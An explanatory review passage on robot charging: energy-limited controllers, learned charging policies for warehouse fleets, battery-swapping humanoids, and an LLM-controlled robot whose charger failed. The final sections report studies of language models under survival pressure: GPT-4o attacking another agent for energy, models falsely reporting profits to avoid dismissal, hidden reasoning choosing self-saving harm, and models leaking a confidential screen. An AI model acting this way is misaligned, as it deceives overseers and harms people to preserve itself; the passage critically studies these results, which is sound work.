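The margin h treats the energy needed to get home as known. *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek et al., 2020) covers journeys that depend partly on chance. In a consumption Markov decision process, each action uses a known amount of a resource, chance affects where the robot ends up, and only certain states refill the supply. The paper's algorithm finds a policy under which the robot never runs out and, with probability 1, keeps returning to a chosen set of target states forever. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows far more slowly with the size of the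 problem than that of an exhaustive search of policies.

Suppose a robot can reach its charger by a ramp, which takes 10 units of energy, or try a lift, which takes 2. The lift works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Trying the lift until it works takes about 2.2 units on average, but no battery is large enough to guarantee success with the lift alone, since it could fail any number of times. To be sure of reaching the charger, the robot must keep 10 units for the ramp, so with 12 units it can safely try the lift once.

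A robot with a moderate depletion penalty might let its battery fall to 4 units and rely on the lift, which fails twice in a row only one time in a hundred. Without the ramp, a robot with the hard limit could never travel from the charger to a place reachable only by the lift, however unlikely the lift was to fail.

The method of Blahoudek and colleagues also does not distinguish between fast and slow safe policies. A robot that reaches its work site once a day forever meets the goal as fully as one that gets there every hour. The researchers left minimising expected energy use for future work.

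A limit can also be combined with learning from reward. In *Learning to Recharge* (2023), Theile and colleagues trained drones in simulation to fly over every part of a target area, stopping to recharge. They used action masks, which remove some of the drone's possible actions before it selects one. The strictest of the three masks, called "invariant", keeps the drone in states from which it can continue safely.

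Theile and colleagues trained agents three times with each mask and three times with none. An agent that violated a constraint received a penalty of 5, and its flight ended. With the weakest mask, agents learned fairly quickly to avoid most crashes but still crashed in 10 to 20 per cent of flights throughout training. The strictest mask helped agents learn to complete the task very early. With the middle mask, they learned it more slowly and less reliably.

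Crash rates during training partly reflect the random actions a learner tries, so they probably overstate how often a trained drone would crash. The experiment still shows that blocking actions has an advantage over penalising their results, because the drone does not have to crash to learn what to avoid. Reward determines what the drone does within the limits, including when it recharges.

### When the energy estimate is wrong

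An energy constraint guarantees a charged battery only if the robot uses no more energy than its controller allows for. In the earlier example, the robot turns for home at 40 metres with 30 per cent charge. If a soft carpet raises its consumption from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent per metre, it arrives with 6 per cent instead of 10. If consumption exceeds 0.75 per cent per metre, 50 per cent above the estimate, the battery runs out on the way.

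At 100 metres, the same rule sends the robot home with 60 per cent charge, and an error of just over 20 per cent in the rate is enough to strand it. A fixed reserve gives less protection the further the robot goes, so a designer who is unsure of the rate should make the reserve grow with distance.

Notomista and Egerstedt assume the fastest possible drain, which protects against this but reduces working time. If the robot actually uses only 0.3 per cent per metre, it gets home from 40 metres away with 18 per cent charge, 8 points above its required reserve.

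The guarantee also requires a charger that works and is free when the robot arrives. Later work has begun to deal with failures. Notomista's slides describe a simulation of six robots with two tasks and six charging stations, in which one robot broke down after 180 seconds and another after 240. He added a constraint to help the group recover. The slides list feasibility and robustness as open questions. If the robot cannot meet all its constraints at once, someone has to decide which one to relax, which raises the same problem of priorities as combining objectives.

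### No price for a flat battery

A robot with a hard energy limit will not run its battery flat, however much task reward it would gain by doing so. An owner wants this from a robot that should work for years, but the limit also forbids running the battery flat when that would be worthwhile. For example, when its work loses value fast enough, the office robot gets the most reward by working until it stops for good.

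Suppose the robot that has to turn back at 40 metres is searching for survivors, and someone is trapped 5 metres further on. Going there and back would use 5 per cent of the battery, so the robot could still get home with 5 per cent left. It turns back anyway, because the constraint forbids using the reserve. If the person were 15 metres further on, the robot could reach them but not return. A rescue team might accept losing the robot to save a life, but the controller rules this out unless someone lowers the limit.

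The designer still has to balance work against the risk of a flat battery when choosing the reserve. Raising it from 10 to 20 per cent gives up another tenth of the battery's capacity on every trip, regardless of the work's value. A depletion penalty lets the robot adjust that balance as the value of the work changes, but the designer then has to estimate how bad a flat battery would be. A fixed reserve would give up little on SlothBot, whose readings are rarely urgent and whose cable hangs high among the trees, but on the rescue robot it could lead to someone's death.

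## Charging decisions in today's warehouses and factories

A hard limit on charge determines when a robot must stop work. A warehouse operator also has to decide how long each robot should charge and whether to charge it early when there is little work. In *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*, Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025) trained a program to make both decisions for a simulated fleet of autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) and compared four rewards for the task.

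### Forty robots and three chargers

The simulation copies a real block-stacking warehouse owned by WEPA, a maker of hygiene paper. Pallets are stacked in lanes on the floor, without racks. The building measures 150 by 80 metres, and the data cover 400,000 orders to store or fetch pallets over 89 days. Trucks collect pallets from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., while the factory sends new ones round the clock.

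Fixed rules determine where each pallet goes and assign the nearest available robot to fetch it, so the learning agent controls only the charging. Forty robots share three charging stations along one wall. A full charge takes half an hour and stores 52 ampere-hours. Each robot uses 15 ampere-hours when loaded and 10 when empty, presumably per hour of driving, so a full battery should last three and a half to five hours.

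A robot like this needs to spend little more than a tenth of its time charging, whereas the office robot spent two thirds of its time at the charger if it always charged fully. Delays arise when robots share a station. Charging from 20 per cent to 100 takes 24 minutes, so if five robots arrive at once, the last waits 96 minutes. If each robot leaves at 40 per cent, the last waits only 24 minutes. Short charges don't increase the energy a station can supply, but they get robots back to work sooner and leave the rest of the charging until the station is less busy.

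### What the agent observes and decides

After each transport job, the agent decides whether the robot should charge and to what level. The target can be any multiple of ten from 30 to 100 per cent that is above the current charge. At 20 per cent or below, the simulator removes the option of not charging, so the robot must charge no matter how many orders are waiting. With this constraint, none of the four rewards needed a penalty for running out of charge.

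The agent observes each robot's charge, the number of free, busy and depleted robots, the queue at each station and the number of waiting orders. It also receives the hour, the day of the week, average travel times and distances, and measures of how full and how orderly the warehouse is.

In a week of 35,000 orders, the agent makes a decision about every 17 seconds. While one robot charges fully, the agent makes about 100 more decisions, mostly about other robots. If orders then run late, it is hard to tell which decision caused the delay.

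The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, while limiting how much the policy can change in each update.

### Four rewards and three simple rules

The operator wants a short service time, which runs from the arrival of an order to its completion. Bischoff and colleagues tried four ways of rewarding this:

- Service-time reward: minus the average service time of the orders completed so far.
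- Queue reward: minus the number of orders waiting.
- Composite reward: the first two combined, with a bonus for having free robots while orders are waiting.
- Shaped reward: the queue reward, with penalties for sending a robot to charge when no station is available or when this leaves no robot free for waiting orders. The agent also earns a bonus for charging when a station is free and no orders are waiting.

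The agent can earn the composite reward's bonus only by keeping robots off the chargers. It cannot hold them idle, because the dispatching rule sends them to work.

Only the shaped reward includes a charging bonus. This bonus applies only when charging doesn't delay any orders, unlike the one that made the can-collecting robot drain its battery. It is not potential-based, though, and a robot at 90 per cent charge can still earn it, so it could cause some needless trips in quiet hours.

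The agent with the shaped reward also had only two charging options, a full charge or none. It trained with an "interrupt" rule that makes any robot above 50 per cent charge leave the charger if there are pallets to fetch and no robot is free. The other three agents could choose from the full range of charge levels and trained without the rule.

For comparison, the researchers tested three rules without learning. With the fixed-threshold rule, robots go to charge when their battery is at 20 per cent and leave when it reaches a set level. With the high–low rule, they leave at the set level if there are pallets to fetch but otherwise charge fully. With the opportunity rule, they charge fully whenever a station is free and no work is waiting.

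### How fast each design served orders

Each agent trained on four weeks of orders, for up to 4 million decisions. Bischoff and colleagues kept the best version of each and tested it on the other weeks. The table gives the average service time in seconds.

| Charging policy | Without interrupt rule | With interrupt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Composite reward | 589 | 582 |
| Queue reward | 675 | 602 |
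| Shaped reward, full charge or none | 720 | 582 |
| Service-time reward | 4,898 | 5,027 |
| Best high–low rule | 702 | 685 |
| Best fixed-threshold rule | 715 | 628 |
| Opportunity rule | 1,223 | 710 |

The interrupt rule lets robots leave the charger early when orders are waiting. Without it, training with the composite reward cut service time by 16 per cent compared with the best simple rule. With it, the best learned policies were only 7 per cent faster than the best simple rule. An operator can therefore get a good part of the benefit from the interrupt rule, without any learning.

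The interrupt rule also changes how fully robots should aim to charge. The best fixed-threshold rule charged to 60 per cent without interrupts and to 90 per cent with them, because a high target does less harm when a robot can leave before reaching it. In tests over all the weeks, fixed targets of 80 per cent or more broke the operator's limits on waiting orders. Adding the interrupt rule to a 100 per cent target shortened service times by a third and nearly halved the longest queue.

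The opportunity rule probably did badly for a similar reason. Robots that start a full charge in a quiet spell are still charging when the next trucks arrive. The interrupt rule sends them back to work, and service time falls by 42 per cent.

### Why the most direct reward failed

The service-time reward scores the agent on exactly what the operator wants, but the agent trained with it took more than eight times as long per order as the agent trained with the composite reward. Bischoff and colleagues conclude that the service-time reward could not guide the agent reliably.

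Its timing helps to explain why. After 30,000 completed orders, one that takes half an hour too long raises the average time per order by only 0.06 seconds, and not until a robot has completed it. The queue penalty grows as soon as an order has to wait and continues until a robot takes the order.

These two rewards measure nearly the same thing, because the number of waiting orders, added up over time, equals the total time orders spend waiting. The results fit this closely, since under every policy in the table, the average service time divided by the average length of the retrieval queue (the queue of pallets to fetch) was between 29 and 33 seconds. The agent with the queue reward therefore had almost the same goal but got much quicker feedback.

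It also beat all the simple rules, with or without interruptions, although its reward has no term for charging. This is good evidence that a fleet can learn when to charge from a task reward, provided the reward arrives promptly and a hard limit keeps the batteries from running flat.

Learning was still unstable. The service-time agent's reward began to fall after about 200,000 decisions and never recovered, and the queue agent's fell after a million. The composite agent performed well until about 3.5 million. Only the shaped agent remained stable to the end.

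### What the guided design gave up

The shaped agent soon settled into nearly fixed choices and explored little. When the researchers switched off the interrupt rule it had trained with, its average service time rose from 582 seconds to 720, longer than with the two better simple rules. At one point 346 retrieval orders were waiting, above the limit of 330. The composite agent's service time rose by only seven seconds without the interrupt rule.

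Bischoff and colleagues see a trade-off between open-ended and guided designs. An open-ended design leaves the agent free to discover good strategies, but training can take longer and is less stable. With a guided design, the agent learns steadily but adapts less well to conditions it has not met.

The experiment supports this only in part. The shaped agent differed from the others in its reward, its choice of actions and its training with interruptions, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The restricted choice of actions alone could explain much of the failure, because an agent that can only order full charges depends on the interrupt rule to shorten them. Without the rule, the fleet's average charge rose from 64 to 80 per cent and orders waited longer. The charging bonus may have had a similar effect. The design that gave the agent the most freedom performed by far the worst,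 so freedom helped only when the reward gave the agent enough guidance.

The test conditions were not very new either. The orders came from different weeks, but the building, the 40 robots and the three chargers stayed the same. The simulated batteries charged at a steady rate and never aged. In eight of the 14 combinations in the table, the longest retrieval queue was 290 orders, which suggests that a burst of arrivals determined it rather than the charging policy. Bischoff and colleagues call for tests in which battery management is the main bottleneck.

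### Other fleets and the price of a short charge

Bischoff and colleagues describe an earlier fleet study that rewarded an agent only for the number of orders that 640 robots fulfilled. The agent chose how many robots to send to charge, starting with those lowest on energy, and the charge level at which they returned to work. It could therefore balance charging against orders for the whole fleet, but could not base a robot's charging on its location.

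Pal, Chauhan and Baranwal (2025), in *Together We Rise*, left the charging decision out of the learning altogether. One agent picks the next warehouse task and another picks a robot for it. For each assignment, the reward is

−(distance from robot to task) − α × (delay before the task starts)

where α sets how much delay counts against distance. When a robot finishes a task with its charge below a threshold, it drives to the nearest available dock, even if other tasks are waiting. Both agents observe every robot's charge, so they can learn to give a distant task to a robot that will not have to leave soon afterwards. They cannot learn to move the threshold.

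Container terminals have peak and off-peak periods, so the value of a working vehicle changes over the day. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Battery-Powered AGV Scheduling and Routing Optimization with Flexible Dual-Threshold Charging Strategy*, therefore use two adjustable charging thresholds for a terminal's driverless vehicles. Shaji, Sobhanan and Defryn (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Battery Management of Autonomous Order Pickers*, apply deep reinforcement learning to charging decisions in warehouses.

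Short charges have a cost of their own, because each one means another trip to the charger. In the WEPA warehouse, the composite agent's robots drove 6 per cent further than robots using the high–low rule. Kumar, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints*, analyse this cost for a single device with a known batch of jobs. If docking takes a fixed set-up time, then

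total time = work + charging + set-up time × number of charges

In one example, a drone with an empty battery has two one-minute deliveries to make. Each delivery needs a minute of charging, and each charging session takes three minutes to set up. If the drone charges before each trip, it completes the deliveries at minutes 5 and 10. If it charges once for both trips, it completes them at minutes 6 and 7, so the first customer waits a minute longer and the second gets the parcel three minutes earlier.

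The order of the jobs also matters when the battery is empty and customers are waiting. Suppose a drone has to make a one-minute trip that needs ten minutes of charging before it, and a two-minute trip that needs one minute of charging. Ignoring set-up time, the drone finishes both at minute 14 in either order. But it makes its first delivery at minute 3 if it starts with the two-minute trip, and at minute 11 if it starts with the one-minute trip.

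Kumar and colleagues prove that the general problem is strongly NP-hard when set-up takes time and jobs need different amounts of energy, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. A live warehouse is harder still because new orders keep arriving and robots compete for chargers. It makes sense, then, that fleets rely on simple rules or learned policies.

### Humanoids that change their own batteries

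Replacing a robot's battery instead of recharging it eliminates the charging time and leaves only the set-up time. Two makers of humanoid factory robots now advertise models that replace their batteries without human help.

In July 2025, *Meet Walker S2* (Lin, 2025) reported that the Shenzhen company UBTECH had announced a robot that could change its own battery without shutting down. UBTECH claims that Walker S2 is the first humanoid to do this and that the swap takes no more than three minutes. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), the robot carries two battery packs and goes to a charging pod when one is nearly empty, typically after two hours of walking or four of standing. It puts the used pack in a charging slot and installs a fresh one while the other pack keeps it running. UBTECH announced in November 2025 that mass production and deliveries had begun.

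Walker S2 can also plug itself in. UBTECH says the robot's system monitors the batteries and chooses between swapping and charging based on task priority. This sounds like the high–low rule, with a quick swap when work is urgent and a slower charge when it can wait. But UBTECH's product page gives no charging threshold, scale of priorities or formula for weighing charge against priority, so a buyer cannot tell whether a robot with 10 per cent charge would finish an urgent job before leaving to swap or charge.

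Boston Dynamics makes similar claims for Atlas. Its *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists a battery life of four hours (two with heavy lifting), a three-minute battery swap and a 90-minute charge. The company's product announcement gives a swap time of less than three minutes. News outlets covered the self-swapping feature in August 2026, but Gonzales (2026), in *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Robot Can Change Its Own Battery*, attributes the swap time to the spec sheet, so the coverage does not independently confirm it.

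According to a Boston Dynamics press release, when Atlas's battery runs low, the robot walks to a station, swaps its batteries and gets back to work. The company does not say in the release how low the charge must be, or whether Atlas takes waiting work into account.

### What a three-minute swap changes

If the manufacturers' figures are right, swapping batteries removes most of the conflict between charging and work. The table shows the share of time an Atlas could spend working, not counting the walk to the station.

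| | Typical use | Heavy lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Full charge in 90 minutes | 73% | 57% |
| Swap in 3 minutes | 99% | 98% |

If a three-minute swap likewise replaced the office robot's 84-minute charge, with everything else as before and β at 0.9997, the robot's total discounted reward would be about 2,820 units, compared with 751 for the best partial charge. It could leave with a full battery every time and work for 87 per cent of its life, without having to decide how long to charge.

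The robot would also have less reason to run flat. Because it can be back at work less than six minutes after leaving, running flat would be the better policy only if work lost half its value in less than about two and a half minutes, instead of five and a half. The designer's choice of reward matters less too, since sending the robot to the station too early wastes minutes instead of hours.

Much of the burden of keeping robots charged moves from the robot to the station. According to Infobae's *El robot humanoide que no necesita humanos* (2026), Atlas still depends on spare batteries, prepared stations and regular maintenance. If eight Atlas robots in typical use swap batteries at evenly spaced times, one arrives every half hour. Each used pack takes 90 minutes to charge, so the station needs three spare packs, counting each robot's batteries as one pack. With heavy lifting, it needs six.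 If all eight robots start a shift together on full batteries and work equally hard, they run low together. The station then needs eight charged packs, and if only one robot can swap at a time, the last waits 21 minutes.

In a summary of earlier research, *Collision avoidance and path finding in a robotic mobile fulfillment system* (2025) compares battery swapping with plug-in and inductive (wireless) charging for warehouse robots. Swapping allows more throughput than plugging in but often costs more per year. Inductive charging gives the fastest throughput because robots can charge while they wait at workstations. They could not have worked during that time anyway, so charging then takes no time away from the task.

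A swap station also needs a charging policy. Cho, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable No-Stockout Charging Scheduling for Battery Swapping Under Time-of-Use Prices*, studied electric-vehicle stations where the price of electricity varies over the day. Their controllers minimise the cost of charging, subject to having a charged battery ready for every arriving vehicle. In a replay of 1,002 swaps recorded by a commercial station over 30 days, two of the controllers served every vehicle and cut energy costs by about half compared with charging each battery immediately. The energy constraint here applies to the station's stock of batteries rather than the charge in any one vehicle.

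## A language model in a robot with a failing charger

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real-world jobs, had a robot whose charger failed while it was controlled by a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody had rewarded this model for charging, but some readers interpreted its output as panic about a flat battery.

### Charging as an instruction

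*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) sets delivery tasks for a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. At each step the language model receives information about the surroundings, reasons in writing and picks one action. It can drive, turn, wait, take photographs, navigate to a point on a map and send messages on Slack, an office chat service. It can also read the battery status and issue a docking command.

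The model receives its objective in words, with no reward attached. The standing instructions describe a robot office manager that should help its users and, when idle, put itself in the best position to help later. Under these instructions, charge has only instrumental value. In two of the six tasks, charging is also part of the assignment. One is to deliver some butter and go back to charge, and in the other a delivery counts as a success only if the robot docks at the end.

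Six models attempted each task five times. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent, while three people who operated the robot remotely with the same tools averaged 95 per cent. In one run, Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived and docked the robot six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking it. Its instructions were to return to the charger, and the robot started every scored run with enough charge, so the quick docking isn't good evidence of a hurry to recharge.

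Newer models do better on other robot tests. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) combines results from several simulated robots into one score, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The best score on a set of navigation tasks was 54 out of 100, with models steering a four-legged robot through a ready-made walking controller. No model controlling a robot arm directly finished more than 5.5 per cent of its tasks. These scores are not comparable with Butter-Bench's, and none of the navigation tasks involved a battery.

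### The docking incident

The charger failed while Andon Labs was still developing the tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot, and the battery was at 19 per cent. The model's instructions were to "redock" and to work step by step with the available tools. It checked that the robot was off the dock, called the docking command and got a timeout error. It sensibly suggested that the robot's sensors might not be detecting the dock, recommended checking this and trying again, and said that someone might have to move the robot closer.

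The model received the same instruction again, and docking failed again. In its second reply, it asked for a person to check for obstacles and make sure the dock had power. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon's co-founder Axel Backlund said that the charger was unplugged or not working, so the model's advice was good.

The published excerpt then skips to the reply that the model numbered 21, an imitation of a computer crash with a message that the system has "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". Reply 22 is about whether a battery percentage exists when nobody observes it. Reply 23 is a set of therapy notes on the robot's "docking anxiety", reply 24 is a play with reviews, and reply 25 is a musical with a song to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

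Sharrock and colleagues were concerned at first, but could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but produced nothing like the earlier monologue. The researchers do not report how many times they tried to reproduce the behaviour.

### What the crisis text responded to

The robot's repeated docking attempts are not evidence that the model was trying to keep the robot running, because docking was the assigned task. A model without that goal would also have tried to dock 25 times if someone had told it to 25 times. Tom's Hardware's *Stressed out LLM powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown* suggests that the model did have the goal and broke down when it could not achieve it, describing the robot as "seemingly knowing its fate" if it could not dock.

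The battery readings do not support the survival interpretation either. The charge was 19 per cent at both the first reply and the 25th, while failures and repeated instructions accumulated in between. If low charge alone had caused the crisis text, that text should have appeared in the first reply.

Backlund remembers the battery going down, and it probably was. The model reported a current of −0.91 amperes, which would drain a battery the size of the office robot's by a percentage point in under two minutes. But it reported the same current, voltage and charge in every later reply, so the published text doesn't show the battery running down. The model may have copied the readings from its own earlier text, or the status command may have returned old data.

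The later replies were also less useful for getting the robot charged. The first two included requests for the help the robot needed, but the later requests were for an exorcism, a robot therapist and a theatre critic. If the purpose had been to save the robot, the model should have kept generating requests for someone to check the dock's power.

Commenters on lukaspetersson's Hacker News post *Our LLM-controlled office robot can't pass butter* suggested that the model was imitating fiction. It had learned from many stories about computers that lose their minds and probably very few accounts of a robot calmly reporting the same error repeatedly. One reply quotes HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Imitation explains the style of the text well, but nobody tested this explanation by training a similar model without such stories.

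Repetition may explain why the model moved from advice to drama. A language model usually continues from a conversation that includes its own earlier replies, so one joke about being stuck in a loop makes another more likely. One commenter instead attributed the change to a software setting that discourages a model from reusing words. Andon Labs does not report using that setting, and a model with it on would probably be less likely to repeat the same three readings in every reply.

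The strongest evidence against a special role for the battery comes from another Andon Labs test, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 ran a simulated vending-machine business. The simulation had no battery, but it also had a repeated event that the model could not stop. Andon's other co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told Latent Space that the model announced it was closing the business, but a daily $2 fee kept leaving its account. The model reported the fee to the FBI as cybercrime, and when it got no reply, its messages became more existential, with urgent warnings in capitals.

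The length of the conversation, which some people suspect causes such breakdowns, does not explain the vending-machine case, because the software showed the model only a fixed-length window of recent text. A better test of the robot would repeat the docking failure with the charge reading fixed at 90 per cent. If the therapy notes and the musical still appeared, the low battery could not be their cause.

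### An offer to repair the charger

The incident prompted Andon Labs to run a deliberate test. The researchers let the robot's battery run low, made the charger appear broken to the model, and offered a repair in exchange for a confidential document on an open laptop at an empty desk. Claude Opus 4.1 sent an image of the screen. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen but gave the laptop's location.

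If these models gave up information to save the robot, they should have been less willing to do so when the battery was full. Sharrock and colleagues report no runs with a full battery, and none in which the battery was low but no repair was offered. They also do not give the number of trials for this test, since the five trials per model and task apply only to the scored deliveries.

The published exchanges contain no offer to repair anything. A person makes an ordinary request of an office robot, asking it to go to a colleague's desk and describe what it sees. Claude Opus 4.1 describes moving boxes and a laptop that seems to show an email inbox, and attaches the picture. It does not mention the charger. Sharrock and colleagues say the model may not have understood that the document was confidential. A model that saw poorly, or that was simply describing the desk as asked, would send the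 same message.

GPT-5 refuses to read out or share the text on the screen, citing security. The person then offers to come and close the laptop if the robot gives its location, and GPT-5 gives it. This may still be a leak, since the model had not checked who was asking, but the purpose in the conversation is to protect the document. GPT-5 adds that it will wait for two minutes and then go to the dock to recharge. If it were treating the charger as broken and bargaining for a repair, it would be unlikely to describe recharging as a routine next step.

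A few extra runs would not have settled the question. Suppose a model shares the image 40 per cent of the time, whatever its battery level. In five runs with a full battery and five with a low one, the number of times it shared the image would differ by at least two about one time in three. Sharing it once with a full battery and three times with a low one would therefore be weak evidence that the battery mattered.

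*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) makes a stronger comparison in an experiment on coding agents and spending limits. It compares agents that are told their budget with agents that receive a placebo sentence, running each of 136 tasks four times, for 544 runs per condition. Other conditions change the wording, add a countdown or insert neutral text. One of the clearest secondary differences came from a comparison involving the placebo, which suggests that extra words can affect an agent even if they contain no information about its budget. The robot test could use a message about a broken printer as its neutral text, to separate the effect of a failing charger from the effect of any bad news.

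### Starvation and dismissal in simulation

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models under a more explicit threat. They placed simulated agents on a grid where standing still uses 1 unit of energy, moving uses 2, and an agent with none left dies. The researchers described the world and the possible actions to the agents but did not tell them to survive.

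In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Each could share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the researchers presented the situation as a game in the instructions. The percentages in this experiment are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials with the original wording and one of six with the game wording. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 never attacked with either wording. If one change of wording can prevent most of the attacks, they are poor evidence for a fixed drive to survive.

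In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but it complied in only a third of trials when the route crossed lethal poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as putting survival before the task. However, Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models that always entered the poison got less than half as far as the best agents on the safe route, apparently because the poison killed them. If so, an agent that turned back could not have delivered the treasure anyway, and its refusal does not show that it preferred survival to success.

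In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models prepare annual reports for a company and told them they would be dismissed if it made repeated losses. All four reported correctly for two profitable years. By the third year of losses, each model was reporting a false profit in two to four of its five runs. The profitable years show that the models could do the calculations, but not whether the threat caused the false reports, because a company has no loss to hide in a profitable year. Testing that would require loss-making years with no threat of dismissal.

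Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a model could save itself by harming people. They asked each model for two sets of thoughts, one that users would see and one that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its visible answers and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. The researchers treat the hidden thoughts as a guide to what the model would really do, but asking for secret thoughts may also prompt a model to write a story about a scheming machine, much as the failed dock seems to have prompted one about a mad computer. Claude Opus 4.1, which had sent the image, chose the harmful option in 2.9 per cent of its hidden answers and refused to choose in about a third of cases, which makes it less likely to be a model that leaks secrets to save itself.

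*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind and concludes that none shows a survival drive like an animal's. It argues that a system may protect itself as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The office robot, for example, returned to its charger only because a flat battery would end its work. If a language model traded a secret for a repair, the experimenter would still have to find out whether self-preservation was its goal or only a means of making the next delivery.

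### Low batteries and working chargers

In 2026 tests where the charger works, language models behave much more ordinarily. In *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026), one language model drafts a plan for a robot to build a wall and a second model corrects it. In the draft, the robot collects material with 25 per cent charge left and reaches the building site with none. When Gemma 3 corrects the plan, it sends the robot to charge before that pick-up. Llama 4 sends it after the pick-up, and the robot reaches the charger with exactly 0 per cent. Both plans pass the energy check, which forbids only a negative charge, but a real robot following Llama 4's plan would run out of power before reaching the charger if it used slightly more energy than expected.

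Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, ran an experiment closer to the Andon incident. OpenAI's o3 controlled a simulated field robot that scanned plants at set locations and had a shelter with a charging station. Software converted the battery reading into one of three words, "okay", "low" or "critical". The instructions covered the shelter and how to dock.

With enough charge, the robot visited five locations without interruption and then returned to the shelter. In the low-battery test, Lima and colleagues started it with little charge, made the battery drain faster and asked for three scans. In repeated trials, the model stopped work when the battery became low, drove the robot back, docked it and charged it. It then resumed the route where it had left off and finished the scans. The researchers do not say how many trials they ran, and the two tests also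 differed in the number of locations. But unlike the Andon test, theirs included a run with enough charge, and the results suggest that the model interrupted its work because of the battery.

The instructions didn't specify how full the battery should be, and o3 usually chose 80, 90 or 100 per cent, varying from run to run. The office robot's best charging time depended on how quickly its work lost value. o3 had no such information about the value of its work, so it had no basis for preferring one charge level to another.

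A more serious weakness the experiment exposed is that the model checks for events only between actions, so if the battery becomes low just after the robot sets off, the robot keeps driving until it arrives. Suppose the robot uses 0.5 per cent of its battery per metre and its next location is 40 metres from the shelter. It could use 20 per cent on the way out and will need another 20 per cent to return, so the low-battery threshold would have to be at least 40 per cent, plus any reserve.

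Lima and colleagues suggest splitting long actions into shorter ones, or monitoring events continuously and making actions easy to cancel. A designer could also let a simpler controller, like the one Notomista and Egerstedt built around an energy limit, decide when to turn back, and use the language model only to plan the scans.
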